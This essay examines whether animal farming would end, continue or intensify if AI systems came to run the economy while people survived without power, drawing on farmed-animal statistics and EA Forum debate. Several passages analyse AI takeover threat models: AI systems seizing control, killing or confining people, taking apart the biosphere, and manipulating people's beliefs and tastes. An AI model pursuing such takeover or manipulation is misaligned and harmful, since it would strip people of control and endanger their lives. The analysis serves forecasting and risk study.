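# Animal farming in futures where people survive but AI systems hold the power

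## Farmed animals today and the ways people could survive without power

Animal farming is the keeping of animals for meat, eggs, milk and materials such as leather and wool. Most of it today is factory farming, which means raising many animals at high density and low cost, with little room for natural behaviour. These farms exist because people buy what they produce and human governments permit them. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make both kinds of decision instead. If AI systems came to run the economy and the state while people went on living, those people would be disempowered survivors, no longer able to steer the economy, the state or the AI systems. Some writers on the future of farming under advanced AI expect animal farming to end, some expect it to go on much as it does now, and others expect it to grow larger and harsher.

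### How many animals farms hold and kill

Slaughterhouses killed almost 90 billion land animals for meat in 2024, including 79 billion chickens, according to *Egg production kills more animals than beef, pork, and lamb combined* (Rosado, 2026). Egg production caused about 14 billion further deaths, more than the roughly 9 billion cattle, pigs, sheep and other land animals besides chickens that were killed for meat. These egg-industry deaths occur because hatcheries kill male chicks, which will never lay eggs, and farms send hens to slaughter once they lay fewer eggs.

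The table's middle column gives the number of animals alive at one time. Its figures all come from the broadest set of estimates, in 80,000 Hours' *Factory farming*, a profile by a careers advice organisation. For yearly deaths, the chicken figures are Rosado's, and the duck figure comes from Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts* (2026). The figures for pigs, cattle, sheep and goats are converted from daily numbers in Welingelichte Kringen's *Elke minuut 149.000 kippen*, a Dutch news summary of data from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). The range for fish is converted from daily estimates from Sentient Media, a news site on animal farming. Shrimp and insect deaths come from 80,000 Hours, and the insect row adds together the estimates for crickets, mealworms and black soldier flies.

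| Group | Alive at one time | Killed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chickens for meat | 10 billion | 79 billion |
| Chickens in egg production | 7–10 billion hens | 14 billion |
| Ducks | 1 billion | 4.2 billion |
| Pigs | 1 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Sheep and goats | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Cattle | 1.5 billion | 0.3 billion |
| Farmed fish | 100–180 billion | 77–124 billion |
| Shrimp | no estimate | 210–530 billion |
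| Farmed insects | 68–86 billion | 850 billion–1.04 trillion |

The figures for land animals killed for meat are fairly solid because they come from national reports to the FAO, which count only animals officially slaughtered for that purpose. The reports leave out deaths in egg production, and the 14 billion figure for those is Rosado's own estimate. Fish are much harder to count because, according to Our World in Data, most records give the tonnage of aquatic animals and not their number, so researchers have to divide by a guessed weight. In total, 80,000 Hours estimates that 1.6 to 4.5 trillion farmed animals are killed each year and 350 to 700 billion are alive at any time. Without invertebrates, for which the evidence of pain is weaker, the ranges are 400 billion to 3 trillion killed and 120 to 210 billion alive. The range for deaths is far wider than the fish row suggests, partly because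 between 15 billion and one trillion fish die on farms before slaughter age.

There is no official definition of a factory farm, so estimates of how many of these animals live on one depend on the definition used. 80,000 Hours defines factory farms as those that keep many animals in a small space with generally poor welfare, and estimates that they hold 97.5% of all farmed animals. The trade publication Green Queen cites estimates of 74% for land animals and 94% when fish are included. By any of these estimates, the typical farmed animal is small and lives in a crowded building, tank or pond.

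### Four futures in which people live on without power

People could lose power to AI gradually, or AI could seize it. A few people could also keep power and use AI to rule everyone else. These possibilities partly overlap, but they differ in who would make decisions about food.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence in small steps, without any seizure of power, as AI replaces people in work, culture and government. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures now serve people tolerably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Once AI can supply the labour and thought, people lose much of both kinds of influence. Firms that insist on human oversight fall behind firms that give it up, and as people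 lose economic power they also lose political influence. Where existing incentives already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may follow those incentives more effectively than human managers did. The process ends in an AI-run economy, in which AI systems do most of the work and make most production and investment decisions. In what the paper calls relative disempowerment, people may still be rich by today's standards while their share of economic influence shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get necessities because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. The paper compares people in that condition to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems they neither understand nor influence. Events might not go that far, and the critique in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) begins from the point that such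 gradual scenarios take uninterrupted technical progress for granted.

An AI takeover is an event in which AI systems gain decisive control against human wishes, whether or not people survive it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, is a rare attempt to estimate how many people would die. Its guess is that, given a takeover, about 50% of the people then living would die in expectation, and that literal extinction is about 25% likely. Extinction as a by-product of industrial expansion accounts for about 15 percentage points of that 25%, and the rest comes from AI systems that actively want people dead and from killing during the takeover itself. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die, which adds about 25 percentage points to expected deaths. The notes include a warning that they are low-effort and the subject is speculative,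 so the figures are best read as one informed person's guess. That guess implies that some people would survive a takeover about three times in four, whereas many people who worry about takeover assume that everyone would die.

AI systems that had seized power might spare people mainly because doing so would take almost none of their resources. Redwood Research estimates that keeping people alive would probably slow industrial expansion by less than a month and use well below a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach, so a very slight preference for human survival would be enough. That preference might come from training, or from trade with other parties who care about people, such as aliens the AI systems might later meet. Redwood Research puts the chance of some such motive at perhaps 85%, and the chance that it would not be enough at about 20%. It could fall short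 because the AI systems are impatient, because several of them are competing in an industrial race, or because tiny priorities never get done. One commenter on Redwood Research's notes accepted the structure of the argument but put the chance that the AI systems would care even a little at no more than 10–15%, arguing that training good enough to instil real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover as well.

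People could survive in this sense without farmland. According to the same notes, a faint motive to keep people alive might be satisfied by a shelter on a planet whose oceans had boiled away. It might even be satisfied by uploads (digital emulations of people's brains), which Redwood Research does not count as deaths if the person consents. Uploads don't eat and a shelter would have no pasture, so a forecast that people survive a takeover doesn't imply that cows will.

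People might also live as wards of AI systems, on a tiny, fixed share of resources, and their lives could still be very good. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* presents this as a likely outcome of the present course of AI development, with or without open conflict. It argues that factory-farmed animals suffer as a side effect of processes that extract value from them, whereas mature superintelligent AI systems would have no use for people and so no reason to put them through anything similar. Wardship would require only minimal goodwill, which the essay compares to the reluctance most people would feel about letting a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out when saving it was easy and safe. Several readers doubted that AI systems would have this goodwill. One pointed out that a billionaire could easily give any particular stranger a few dollars but doesn't, and another said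 the arrangement was so fragile that a small change in the burden of keeping people alive would lead to extinction. The argument also applies only to people, since farm animals would still have a use as long as somebody with the means wanted to eat them.

In the remaining future, a small group of people rules through AI systems that obey it. Kulveit and colleagues note that much of the existing debate about AI and power concerns this kind of concentration, and they present their own scenario alongside it. Redwood Research's definition of takeover excludes rule by such a group. For the billions of people outside the group, daily life might look much the same as under AI rule. For farmed animals the difference could be large, because the rulers would still have human appetites, habits and perhaps scruples.

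### An accounting identity

Arguments about whether farming would grow or shrink often run several quantities together. A simple identity separates them:

**animals killed per year = people × kilograms eaten per person × share that comes from farmed animals ÷ kilograms per animal, plus non-food uses**

"Kilograms eaten" covers meat, eggs, milk and their substitutes. It measures the amount supplied, including the roughly 14% of food from land animals that goes to waste. The share is what remains after subtracting wild catch and animal-free products (plant-based products, fermentation products, and cultivated meat grown from animal cells in tanks). Kilograms per animal is the food obtained for each animal that dies, including those that die before slaughter. Non-food uses include leather, fur and animals bred for research.

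*Global meat supply quadrupled since 1961* (Cakirtekin, 2026) reports, from an FAO study, that world meat output from land animals rose from about 71 million tonnes in 1961 to 361 million in 2022. That is about 45 kilograms for each of the world's eight billion people. Dividing the same tonnage by the roughly 88 billion land animals killed for meat in 2024 gives about 4 kilograms per animal, though chickens make this average much lower. The mismatch in years introduces only a small error. Egg production yields nearly 7 kilograms of eggs per animal killed.

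The term for kilograms per animal is easy to overlook, but it greatly affects how many animals are killed. Suppose a steer yields 250 kilograms of meat and a chicken yields 2. Someone who eats 50 kilograms a year then accounts for a fifth of a steer or 25 chickens, so a population that switched from beef to chicken would kill more than a hundred times as many animals for the same amount of meat. Switching to shrimp or insects would multiply the number again.

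The harm to farmed animals depends on how long they live and in what conditions, as well as on how many are killed. When a population is steady, dividing the number of animals alive at one time by the number killed per year gives their average lifespan. On 80,000 Hours' figures, that is about seven or eight weeks for chickens raised for meat, eight months for pigs and five years for cattle. Conditions also vary widely. A caged hen has around 0.07 square metres, too little to turn or flap her wings normally. Cattle typically have 5 to 10 square metres each, and 80,000 Hours judges that they are treated better overall.

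The three views about farming all concern transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did, but they differ on which terms it would change. People who expect farming to end think either that the share from farmed animals will fall close to zero as animal-free products improve, or that the number of people who eat will collapse. People who expect continuity think no term will change much, and some of them point to lock-in, in which a value, law or arrangement becomes very hard to change for a very long time. People who expect farming to become larger and harsher think cheaper production will raise the kilograms each person eats. Production could become cheaper through a lower feed conversion ratio, the kilograms of feed an animal needs to gain a kilogram of weight. They also expect production to shift towards smaller animals, and conditions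 to worsen because precision livestock farming, which uses sensors, software and machines to monitor and manage animals automatically, allows farms to crowd them further.

The same identity can be applied to Redwood Research's guess. If 35% of people died in a takeover short of extinction, and the 5.2 billion survivors ate as people do now, slaughterhouses would still kill about 57 billion land animals a year for meat. The three views differ on whether survivors would eat that way.

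### A debate that assumed things went well

The largest public discussion of AI and farmed animals so far took place on the EA Forum, the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited money and time. From 23 to 29 March 2026, its users debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The organiser, Toby Tremlett, had first proposed a broader wording about "other sentient beings" three weeks earlier, in *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic* (Tremlett, 2026). In the discussion thread, *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026), Tremlett deliberately let participants interpret "AGI" and "goes well" for themselves.

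Steven Rouk, a participant, described the final result in the thread as a slight majority for disagreement, with clusters at "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree" and a large gap around "mostly agree". It is hard to infer much more from the result. Michael Dickens put the chance of a good outcome for animals at about 70% and, because the poll defined "probably" as 70%, decided he should vote in the exact middle. Jim Buhler voted 0% agree but said he did not expect a bad outcome either, because he thought nobody's judgement on the question would beat chance.

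The "if" matters more for disempowered survivors. The event's page, the EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, describes the topic as outcomes for animals in worlds where developers have successfully aligned AGI with human values, which excludes most of the futures described above. According to the organiser's round-up, *Best of*, 18 posts were written for the week. The five it highlights cover cultivated meat, practical measures for animals, the limits of prediction, wild animals, and the overlap between animal welfare and AI alignment. None of them is mainly about survivors without power.

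Buhler came closest, in a reply to another participant. He remarked that, without work on AI safety, one should expect a misaligned AI to seize control, and that farming would probably end because such an AI "kills or disempowers humans". If everyone dies, the number of people in the identity is zero and farming ends. But if people survive without power, every term is still undetermined, and he gives no reason there to think that farming would stop.

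Some arguments from the debate carry over more easily than others to a world where AI systems hold the power. Peter Wildeford distinguished two readings of the statement. The first is that whatever makes AGI go well for people also makes it go well for animals. On that reading, he thought the result would depend on how human morality develops, but this reasoning doesn't apply if people no longer have the power to act on their morality. The second reading is about what a world that has gone well for people would look like. Wildeford expected rapid growth and new technology to shift such a world away from factory farming, though he thought this was far from guaranteed. An AI-run economy could also have that growth and technology, but human buyers and voters would not have the power to choose how to use them.

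## The view that animal farming would end

Wildeford expects that growth and new technology would draw society away from factory farming, and a stronger version of this view is that animal farming would end altogether. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy describes optimists who expect AI to bring an explosion of wealth, technology and moral concern that makes factory farming obsolete. Human moral concern would matter little once people had lost power, but three other arguments that farming would end don't depend on it. Farmed animals might lose their economic use, the people who buy animal products might die or lose their power, or AI industry might take the land, energy and feed crops that farms need.

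### Animals that lose their use

Tractors replaced oxen, and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. Lizka and West (2025), in *A shallow review of what transformative AI means for animal welfare*, expect some technology, perhaps one that nobody knows of today, to replace farmed animals in the same way. Their argument has three premises:

1. People keep farmed animals in huge numbers because the animals do a job, mainly turning feed into food that people like.
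2. When a technology does an animal's job better, people stop keeping large numbers of that animal.
3. Transformative AI will lead to a technology that produces such food better than animals do.

Lizka and West tentatively conclude that few farmed animals would remain in a world transformed by AI. They mostly think about AI rather than animals, spent about three days on the review, and asked readers to treat it as rough notes.

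*Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* begins its case for the third premise by considering the best way of making meat. Nobody would expect the best possible chair to be able to suffer, since suffering takes a complex brain, and it would be nearly as odd if the best way of making meat needed one. A brain uses energy and adds nothing to the meat. Wild animals need brains to move around and survive, but a meat producer could grow the muscle alone.

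This reasoning concerns the best possible process, and even that might save little for some animals. According to *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, shrimp need less than 2 kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain, so cultivated shrimp might never be cheaper than farmed shrimp, although cultivated beef might become cheaper than farmed beef. If cattle farming ended but shrimp farming continued, the number of animals killed would hardly change.

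The comparison with oxen also leaves out buyers' preferences. Farmers who switched to tractors got the same ploughed field, but some people care whether their meat came from an animal. *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, an essay on the blog Bentham's Bulldog, cites surveys in which most people in the United States and Britain said they would try cultivated meat, but only about 13% said they would prefer it to ordinary meat.

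Lizka and West concede part of this. They think the reasons for keeping animals in a transformed world would mostly be sentimental, and that sentiment would favour wild animals over farmed ones. Still, they don't rule out farming, and they name nostalgia as one thing that could preserve it. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* questions how far nostalgia would go. People who miss traditional farming picture animals in open pasture, so factory farms would keep only customers nostalgic enough to want real animals but not enough to pay for pasture. *But why would the AI kill us?* points out that horse numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and that the remaining horses are there because some people like them. If farm animals followed the same path, some farms would survive with far fewer animals than today.

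Animals could also have new uses. Lizka and West mention using an animal as a living bioreactor to make a useful protein, and a reader of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* listed organs for transplant, research animals, fur and food for pets. Some of these uses need no human customers, so an AI-run economy could keep animals for them whatever happened to people.

The lost-function argument applies even if people aren't in charge. Firms in an AI-run economy would have the same reason as human firms to drop a costlier process, and Lizka and West expect efficiency to determine much of what powerful AI systems do, whatever values those systems have. Even farming kept for sentimental reasons could disappear, since it would last only if survivors had money to support it or the AI systems chose to indulge them. But somebody has to develop the replacement, and if survivors account for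 a tiny share of all spending, the market for better meat would be tiny too. Existing farms might then continue because nobody had bothered to replace them. Very cheap AI research would remove that obstacle.

### Farms that lose their buyers

Buhler's remark that a takeover would probably end farming, made in the discussion thread that Tremlett opened, was about credit. If AI safety work keeps people alive and in control, and they later switch to cultivated meat, he doesn't think the work has benefited farmed animals, because farming wouldn't have continued without those people in the first place. His fuller argument runs as follows:

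1. Farming on any large scale exists only because people with power want what it produces.
2. A misaligned AI that took over would kill people or take away their power.
3. So a takeover would probably end farming.
4. If people stay in control, farming continues at least until they ban it or give it up, and that would happen later than a takeover.
5. So farmed animals would suffer more in total if people stay in control.

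The last step compares two end dates. Suppose a takeover in 2035 would end farming at once, and people who stayed in control would end it in 2065. Human control would then mean 30 more years of farming, or about 2.6 trillion more land animals killed for meat at the 2024 rate of about 88 billion a year. The gap could be much shorter, but Buhler argues that human control always adds some farmed suffering. He assumes that farmed animals' lives are, on balance, worse than no life at all. He also thinks the gap could be long, because fish, shrimp and insect farming might grow even if people cared deeply about animals.

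Buhler nonetheless declines to say whether preventing a takeover would be good or bad for animals overall, because most of the uncertainty concerns wild animals. People who stayed in control might learn to help wild animals, or might reduce their numbers by using more land, which would be good only if those animals' lives are worse than not existing. An AI that killed everyone might also destroy wildlife. One writer puts the chance that human activity will reduce wild animal suffering at about 65%. Buhler sees no reason to prefer this estimate to 37%, so he suspends judgement.

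The second premise is the argument's weak point if people survive without power, because they would still eat. Buhler considers an AI that disempowers people but preserves farms, and calls this "undeniably unlikely". He reasons that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to want energy or raw materials, whereas wanting to keep farms would be a random quirk.

That reply fits an indifferent AI that seizes power suddenly, which is also the kind least likely to leave anyone alive. Where people do survive, the AI systems may have some reason to keep them alive, and a system that feeds people might give them the food they ask for, even if it didn't care about farms. In gradual disempowerment, farms would keep running without anyone deciding to preserve them, as long as somebody paid for what they produced.

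If people survived a takeover but lost power, the order of Buhler's two dates could also reverse. Buhler accepts that people in control might ban farming. Survivors without power couldn't, though they might lose their taste for meat. If the AI systems were indifferent to farming and survivors kept eating meat, farming could continue past the date when a self-governing humanity would have abolished it. Farmed animals would then suffer more after a takeover than without one.

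Animal farming might also lose its buyers peacefully. In a comment on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*, someone from the AI safety field wrote that most colleagues were resigned to biological people disappearing after transformative AI, even in the best scenarios. When another reader objected that some people would refuse to become uploads, the commenter described the usual view more mildly, saying that some people would live on much as the Amish do today, without being a major force in the world. The Amish keep cows and chickens, so the comparison suggests that animal farming would continue on a small scale rather than end.

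### Industry that outbids farms

Farms might close even if people still wanted their products and nothing better had replaced them. The argument for this is simple:

1. Farms need land, energy and feed crops.
2. An AI-run economy could get more value from the same land and energy by using them for data centres, power plants and factories.
3. Land and energy go to whoever can get the most value from them.
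4. So farms lose their inputs and shut down.

Writers usually make this argument about people or about nature as a whole, so its application to farms has to be inferred. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to people in their account of absolute disempowerment. *But why would the AI kill us?* considers an AI that cares about no living thing. Such an AI could burn plants and animals as fuel, and if it captured most of the sun's output, the Earth would freeze. Either outcome would end animal farming, but people would die out too.

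A long reply under that post disputes how much an AI would gain, arguing, much as Redwood Research does, that it would give up almost nothing by sparing people. The reply also treats climate damage from very fast industrial growth as a much more likely danger than the loss of sunlight. Even so, farms are more exposed than people. An AI that didn't want to slow its expansion at all could put people in shelters and feed them from tanks or indoor crops, while the pastures and feed fields outside failed.

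Competition for land would also raise the cost of meat more than the cost of bread, because animals eat several kilograms of feed for each kilogram they gain. If rival uses of land pushed the price of grain from 30 cents a kilogram to 90, a kilogram of grain for bread would cost 60 cents more, while a kilogram of weight on a pig that eats 3 kilograms of grain to gain it would cost $1.80 more. People with little money would give up meat long before bread, and a supplier feeding them at its own expense would have the same reason to cut meat first.

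Whether this ends farming depends on how poor the survivors are. They could probably pay the higher price in relative disempowerment, but they couldn't in absolute disempowerment. Competition for land would also be weaker in some futures. For example, one reader of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* suggested that digital minds might take the rest of the universe and leave the Earth to biological creatures.

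### No room for farms at all

Michael Dickens goes further than any of these arguments. He thinks only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows or stops, or superintelligent AI makes the world so strange that factory farming cannot survive. His main reason is that AGI would replace human labour and judgement in every field, as well as speeding up research. He expects the politics that give farm lobbies their power to disappear too, so he rejects the common forecast that AI will make cultivated meat work but those lobbies will keep it off the market.

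A comment on *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* similarly argues that, with close to 100% unemployment, it makes little sense to predict that today's political opposition would slow cultivated meat. The reply conceded that most of the article's conclusions would not hold if superintelligence followed soon after AGI.

Dickens expects a misaligned superintelligence to wipe out all life on Earth, which would end farming but leave no disempowered survivors. His rough odds are less absolute, though. In July 2025, in a discussion under Lizka and West's review, the animal advocate Lewis Bollard sorted possible worlds in 2050 into six outcomes. Dickens gave 65% to the one with no physical people left (50% for everyone dying and 15% for mind uploads or something similar), 15% to people remaining while food changes completely, and 15% to AGI not arriving. He put almost nothing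 on AGI being merely as important as the internet. That leaves about 5% for the two outcomes in which society changes radically but people go on eating similar food, with or without McDonald's.

Dickens gave similar food only a 5% probability, but most of the other 95% covers worlds with no people to feed or no AGI. Among the outcomes in which AGI arrives and physical people remain, similar food accounts for about a quarter of his probability. His figures are only guesses, and similar food could still come from tanks. Even so, his confidence that farming would end comes in good part from his expectation that people would die.

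In the same discussion, Dickens argued that McDonald's would look as alien a decade after transformative AI as it would have in medieval times. Michael St Jules replied that most people alive a decade later would be the same people, with much the same tastes and habits, because values shift mainly as new generations replace old ones. Survivors without power would also keep their tastes, but they might have no say in whether anyone satisfied them.

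Matt Reardon, who comes to the question from AI safety, was responding to *Intergalactic Torture Chambers*, which gives cultivated meat only a 56% chance of replacing factory farms and warns that farms might spread to other planets. He argues that predicting that farming will spread requires narrower assumptions than predicting that it won't. He also argues that a civilisation able to settle space could get far higher returns from matter and energy than by building new worlds for meat-eaters, and that keeping farms would take "a pathological obsession with maintaining traditions". His published statement gives no probability. The claim that he is 99% certain comes from a reader's comment on *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete*.

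That article answers Reardon point by point. Predicting that people will stop eating meat requires assuming that future people will differ from present ones, which is also a narrow assumption. Returns depend on what someone values, and people today could eat soybeans directly but choose to feed them to animals. As for tradition, most people wouldn't see their attachment to ordinary meat as pathological.

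These replies assume that AI serves human values. Where AI systems hold the power, they decide what counts as a return, and Reardon's second claim becomes stronger. One commenter observed that a company that wanted to mine Venus would send robots instead of making the planet habitable for human miners, and robots don't eat meat. An AI-run economy would have little reason to build farms on new planets. But Reardon's statement is about expansion into space, and such an economy could still leave existing farms on Earth running.

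## The view that animal farming would continue much as it is

Some writers accept that AI could change the economy enormously and still expect farms to go on raising animals for food. One reason, which Lewis Bollard points to in Open Philanthropy's *What could AI mean for animals?*, is that the world already has enough wealth to end factory farming many times over and people choose not to. If that is right, AI won't end farming just by making everyone richer. People's preferences, and how slowly people and institutions change, would matter more than wealth.

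### When both kinds of meat are cheap

*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* makes the main argument for continuity. It predicts that AI systems will first improve themselves, then take over office work, and only then transform physical production, as robots build factories that build more robots. Cultivated meat is a factory product, so it would become affordable in that last stage, when robots run the plants, equipment costs little and AI has greatly improved control over living cells.

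Animal farming would get cheaper at the same time and for the same reasons. Robots would tend the animals, barns would cost less to build, and breeders would know more about genetics and disease. Once buildings, machines and labour cost very little, most of the remaining cost of either product would be the crops used to make it, such as corn or soy. The writer doesn't claim to know which product would end up cheaper.

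The difference in price might not matter to a rich buyer. A millionaire who could buy a year's animal meat for $10 or a year's cultivated meat for $10.25 would not choose on the basis of 25 cents. Taste, habit and a liking for food that seems natural would decide instead, and the writer thinks these favour animals. One sign is the rise in the United States of the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, whose supporters tend to distrust highly processed food. The writer puts the chance that AI will make factory farms obsolete at only about one in three, if people as we know them still exist. Rethink Priorities' *AI and cultivated meat* reports considerable disagreement about when, if ever, cultivated meat will displace the ordinary kind at scale.

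Even if price stopped mattering, farms could still lose on quality. In the same Open Philanthropy newsletter, Bollard argues that animals' bodies limit how much more efficient AI can make farming. AI systems that start from cells could arrange them into food that is tastier and more nutritious than anything evolution produced. A reader of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* added that cultivated meat would be free of salmonella and traces of veterinary drugs. The writer replied that AI would largely solve those problems for ordinary meat too, and that such pitches haven't persuaded many people so far. But most people surveyed about cultivated meat have never eaten it, so their answers are weak evidence of what people would choose after twenty years of seeing it in every shop.

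The millionaire in the example both chooses the meat and pays for it, which survivors without power might be unable to do. *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025) argues that almost everyone already lives without any influence over world events, so a civilisation managed by AI might make little difference to most people in practice. Similarly, no single shopper today influences how farms work, although shoppers do so collectively because farms produce what they buy. Survivors could therefore keep their diets after losing political power, but only if they still had enough money to buy the same food.

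If an AI system bought the food for them, the 25 cents would matter again, because it comes to $2 billion a year across eight billion people. A system whose only goal was to feed people cheaply would buy the animal meat at $10. If the prices were reversed, it would stop buying animal meat. Another reader of the essay suggested that producers might switch to cultivated meat before consumers do, because producers would then avoid disease outbreaks, antibiotics and slaughterhouses. That reason would matter more in an economy where AI systems run the firms and customers' wishes have less influence.

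The writer also hopes that farms would treat animals better if they did continue. Farms treat animals badly largely because better treatment costs money, and that cost would shrink relative to people's wealth until they could easily afford welfare laws or automated inspections. But the writer concedes that people already decline many improvements that would cost them almost nothing. Survivors without power couldn't pass welfare laws, so any improvement would depend on the AI systems.

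### Beliefs that AI helps people keep

The equal-cheapness argument works only if people go on wanting meat from animals, and a wise and persuasive AI might talk them out of it. Buck Shlegeris, of Redwood Research, gives a reason to doubt that it would in *Christian homeschoolers in the year 3000*, though the essay isn't about food. He imagines a religious community that wants to keep its children away from outside ideas. Today, parents who try this have to vet books and websites, find like-minded families and accept that their children may struggle in the wider economy. The work is exhausting and only partly effective. Even then, the children grow up and leave, and the older generation eventually dies.

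AI could remove all of these limits. It could write ten thousand novels that share the community's values and are as gripping as bestsellers, teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and monitor everything a child sees online. If nobody needed to work, isolation would no longer harm anyone's job prospects. If medicine ended ageing, the elders who set the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025.

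Shlegeris says that many people he knows expect such communities to change their minds once they have thought carefully and seen the evidence. But he thinks most people would keep a belief at the core of their identity if they had to choose between it and the principle of believing whatever they would believe if better informed. If an AI told devout Christians that their faith was unfounded, he thinks they would switch to a competitor that agreed with them. He isn't confident that this will happen, but he considers the possibility worth exploring.

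*AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* makes a similar prediction about meat. An AI might tell someone that cultivated meat is as good as ordinary meat, or better. A person attached to the idea of animals living happily in a pasture until they have "one bad day" might ignore it, and a rich enough world might even supply the pasture. This is a weak argument that factory farming would continue, since the person wants a pasture and not a crowded shed. But an AI that controlled what the person saw, using the filters Shlegeris describes, could let them go on believing in the pasture while they ate chicken from the shed, much as some packaging does now.

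Shlegeris explicitly assumes that AI doesn't take over, that power stays spread among people roughly as it is today, and that governments share the gains widely enough for most people to afford AI assistants. At least some of these conditions would no longer hold for disempowered survivors. They might still think of meat as natural and right for a thousand years, since keeping a belief takes almost no resources, but they could do so without having the land, feed and animals to produce any.

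Their tastes might not last either. Shlegeris also expects AI systems to compile detailed files on individuals and work out how to manipulate each of them, because the labour would cost so little. If AI systems ran the food companies, they could use the same methods to make customers prefer whatever was most profitable to sell, whether or not it came from an animal.

### Practices that have never ended quickly

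In *AI does not absolve us of helping animals*, the writer responds to an interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Bollard whether his aim was just to make conditions more tolerable until AI solved the problem. The writer asks whether anything has ever gone from everywhere to nowhere in ten years. Slavery did not, since its abolition took far longer and is still incomplete. Tens of millions of people are slaves today, compared with about 12.5 million in the whole Atlantic slave trade.

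The writer expects AI to follow the path of nuclear power. After about 70 years of nuclear power, some 440 plants generate about 9% of the world's electricity. By the writer's rough estimate, replacing all fossil fuels with nuclear power would cost $7 trillion to $30 trillion, excluding transmission costs and corruption, a sum the world could afford. The world hasn't done so because a few accidents, which killed a few hundred people over several decades, frightened the public, even though air pollution from fossil fuels kills about five million people a year. The writer predicts that accidents or terrorism involving AI will kill dozens or hundreds of people, and that Western governments will then restrict it severely. Even if AI made cultivated meat as cheap as chicken, someone would still have to persuade regulators to approve it, restaurants to serve it and sceptical customers to try it.

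A commenter replied that the essay underestimates how transformative truly transformative AI would be. The writer answered that society would probably keep going as it is, much as it did after the arrival of the internet. In *The future will be weirder than that*, Michael Dickens quotes an analogy from the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo that shows why ten years may be the wrong timescale. Someone in England experiences the 500 years from 1520 to 2020 as five years. Railways appear in January of the fourth year and are everywhere by February. People living beside AI systems that think and act 100 times faster than they do might see change at that pace. Horses are still common months after the first cars appear, but those months stand for decades of real history, so even a persistent old practice might last only months or a few years longer.

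Farming could still be among the last industries to change. According to *Incumbents might be replaced during AI takeoff*, agriculture depends less on mental work than almost any other industry, so AI that automates thinking might not affect it much at first. The big meat companies are also hard to challenge, because a rival needs a lot of money and can do little to make its product stand out. This protection could fail once robots start building factories, because new companies could then grow quickly using methods that the old ones, with billions tied up in existing plants, would struggle to copy.

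The newcomers might sell cultivated meat or run highly automated animal farms with lower prices. The essay also suggests that once technological progress slowed, the industry could settle into a new equilibrium, and whatever system had won might last a long time. A reader objected that meat production has been open to disruption before, since today's system looks nothing like the one of 75 or 100 years ago. The writer agreed and limited the claim to farming that has already industrialised.

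The prediction about regulation doesn't apply to disempowered survivors, because an AI that governments had severely restricted wouldn't be running the economy. But *AI does not absolve us of helping animals* also considers two milder futures. In one, AI agents capture about a fifth of the world's electricity and people have to live with it, as Mexico does with its drug cartels. The paper sees no implications for animals either way. In the other, most people spend their days watching addictive media made by AI, and the paper says factory farming would probably continue. Both futures resemble an early stage of gradual disempowerment, when people have lost control of something important but still earn money and buy food.

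Human habits would explain less at a later stage, because firms run by AI needn't be slow to change. But if farming could end only through persuasion, it might still last, because the people activists persuaded would have no power to end it. One argument in the discussion of *Cultivated meat isn't necessarily a solved problem under AGI* is that animal activists should campaign for a pause in AI development, partly because they will probably have no power after AGI arrives.

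### An Earth left to people

AI systems might expand into space and leave the Earth to people, who would go on farming animals because nobody stopped them. A reader of *AI probably won't make factory farms obsolete* raised this possibility. The reader thinks biological people are less likely than not to exist in the far future, but added that digital minds might take a thousand years to settle even the nearest star system. At the 2024 rate, farms would kill about 8.8 trillion land animals for meat in a century and 88 trillion in a thousand years.

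This scenario fits disempowered survivors better than the arguments about cheap meat, identity or slow change. Survivors would need only land, animals and enough knowledge to raise them. They wouldn't need income from the AI systems or influence over them, and the AI systems wouldn't need to care about farms. If survivors had lost the machines and global trade that support today's farms, their own might be less productive, but they could still keep chickens and grow feed with existing methods.

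It is uncertain whether AI systems would leave the Earth alone. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* observes that the species now under threat are the ones that are hard for people to preserve. People have trouble noticing the harm they do, coordinating to prevent it and putting up with the damage a species causes. Far more capable AI systems should find all of this easier. But Redwood Research warns that industrial expansion might break up the biosphere for energy and materials, or take apart the Earth itself. Expansion would also start on Earth, so the planet would be most useful to AI systems before they had much industry elsewhere.

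Leaving people with a working planet would require the AI systems to give up more than keeping people alive in shelters would. They would have to limit heat, pollution and mining across the whole surface, because feed crops and pasture need a tolerable climate. AI systems that considered small harms to people in every decision might do this. AI systems that cared only about the final arrangement of all the matter they could reach might value a preserved Earth and still sacrifice it, because the delay caused by preserving it would lose them resources in distant galaxies.

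The AI systems would also have to decide whether people left on Earth were a threat, since people might build a rival AI. Killing everyone would be a simple way to prevent that. But AI systems with far more computing power than the Earth could supply might not worry about anything people built, and could leave people to run their own societies. They might also choose something in between, such as forbidding large computers. That would deprive people of the AI research most likely to make cultivated meat cheap, so animal farming might continue for centuries.

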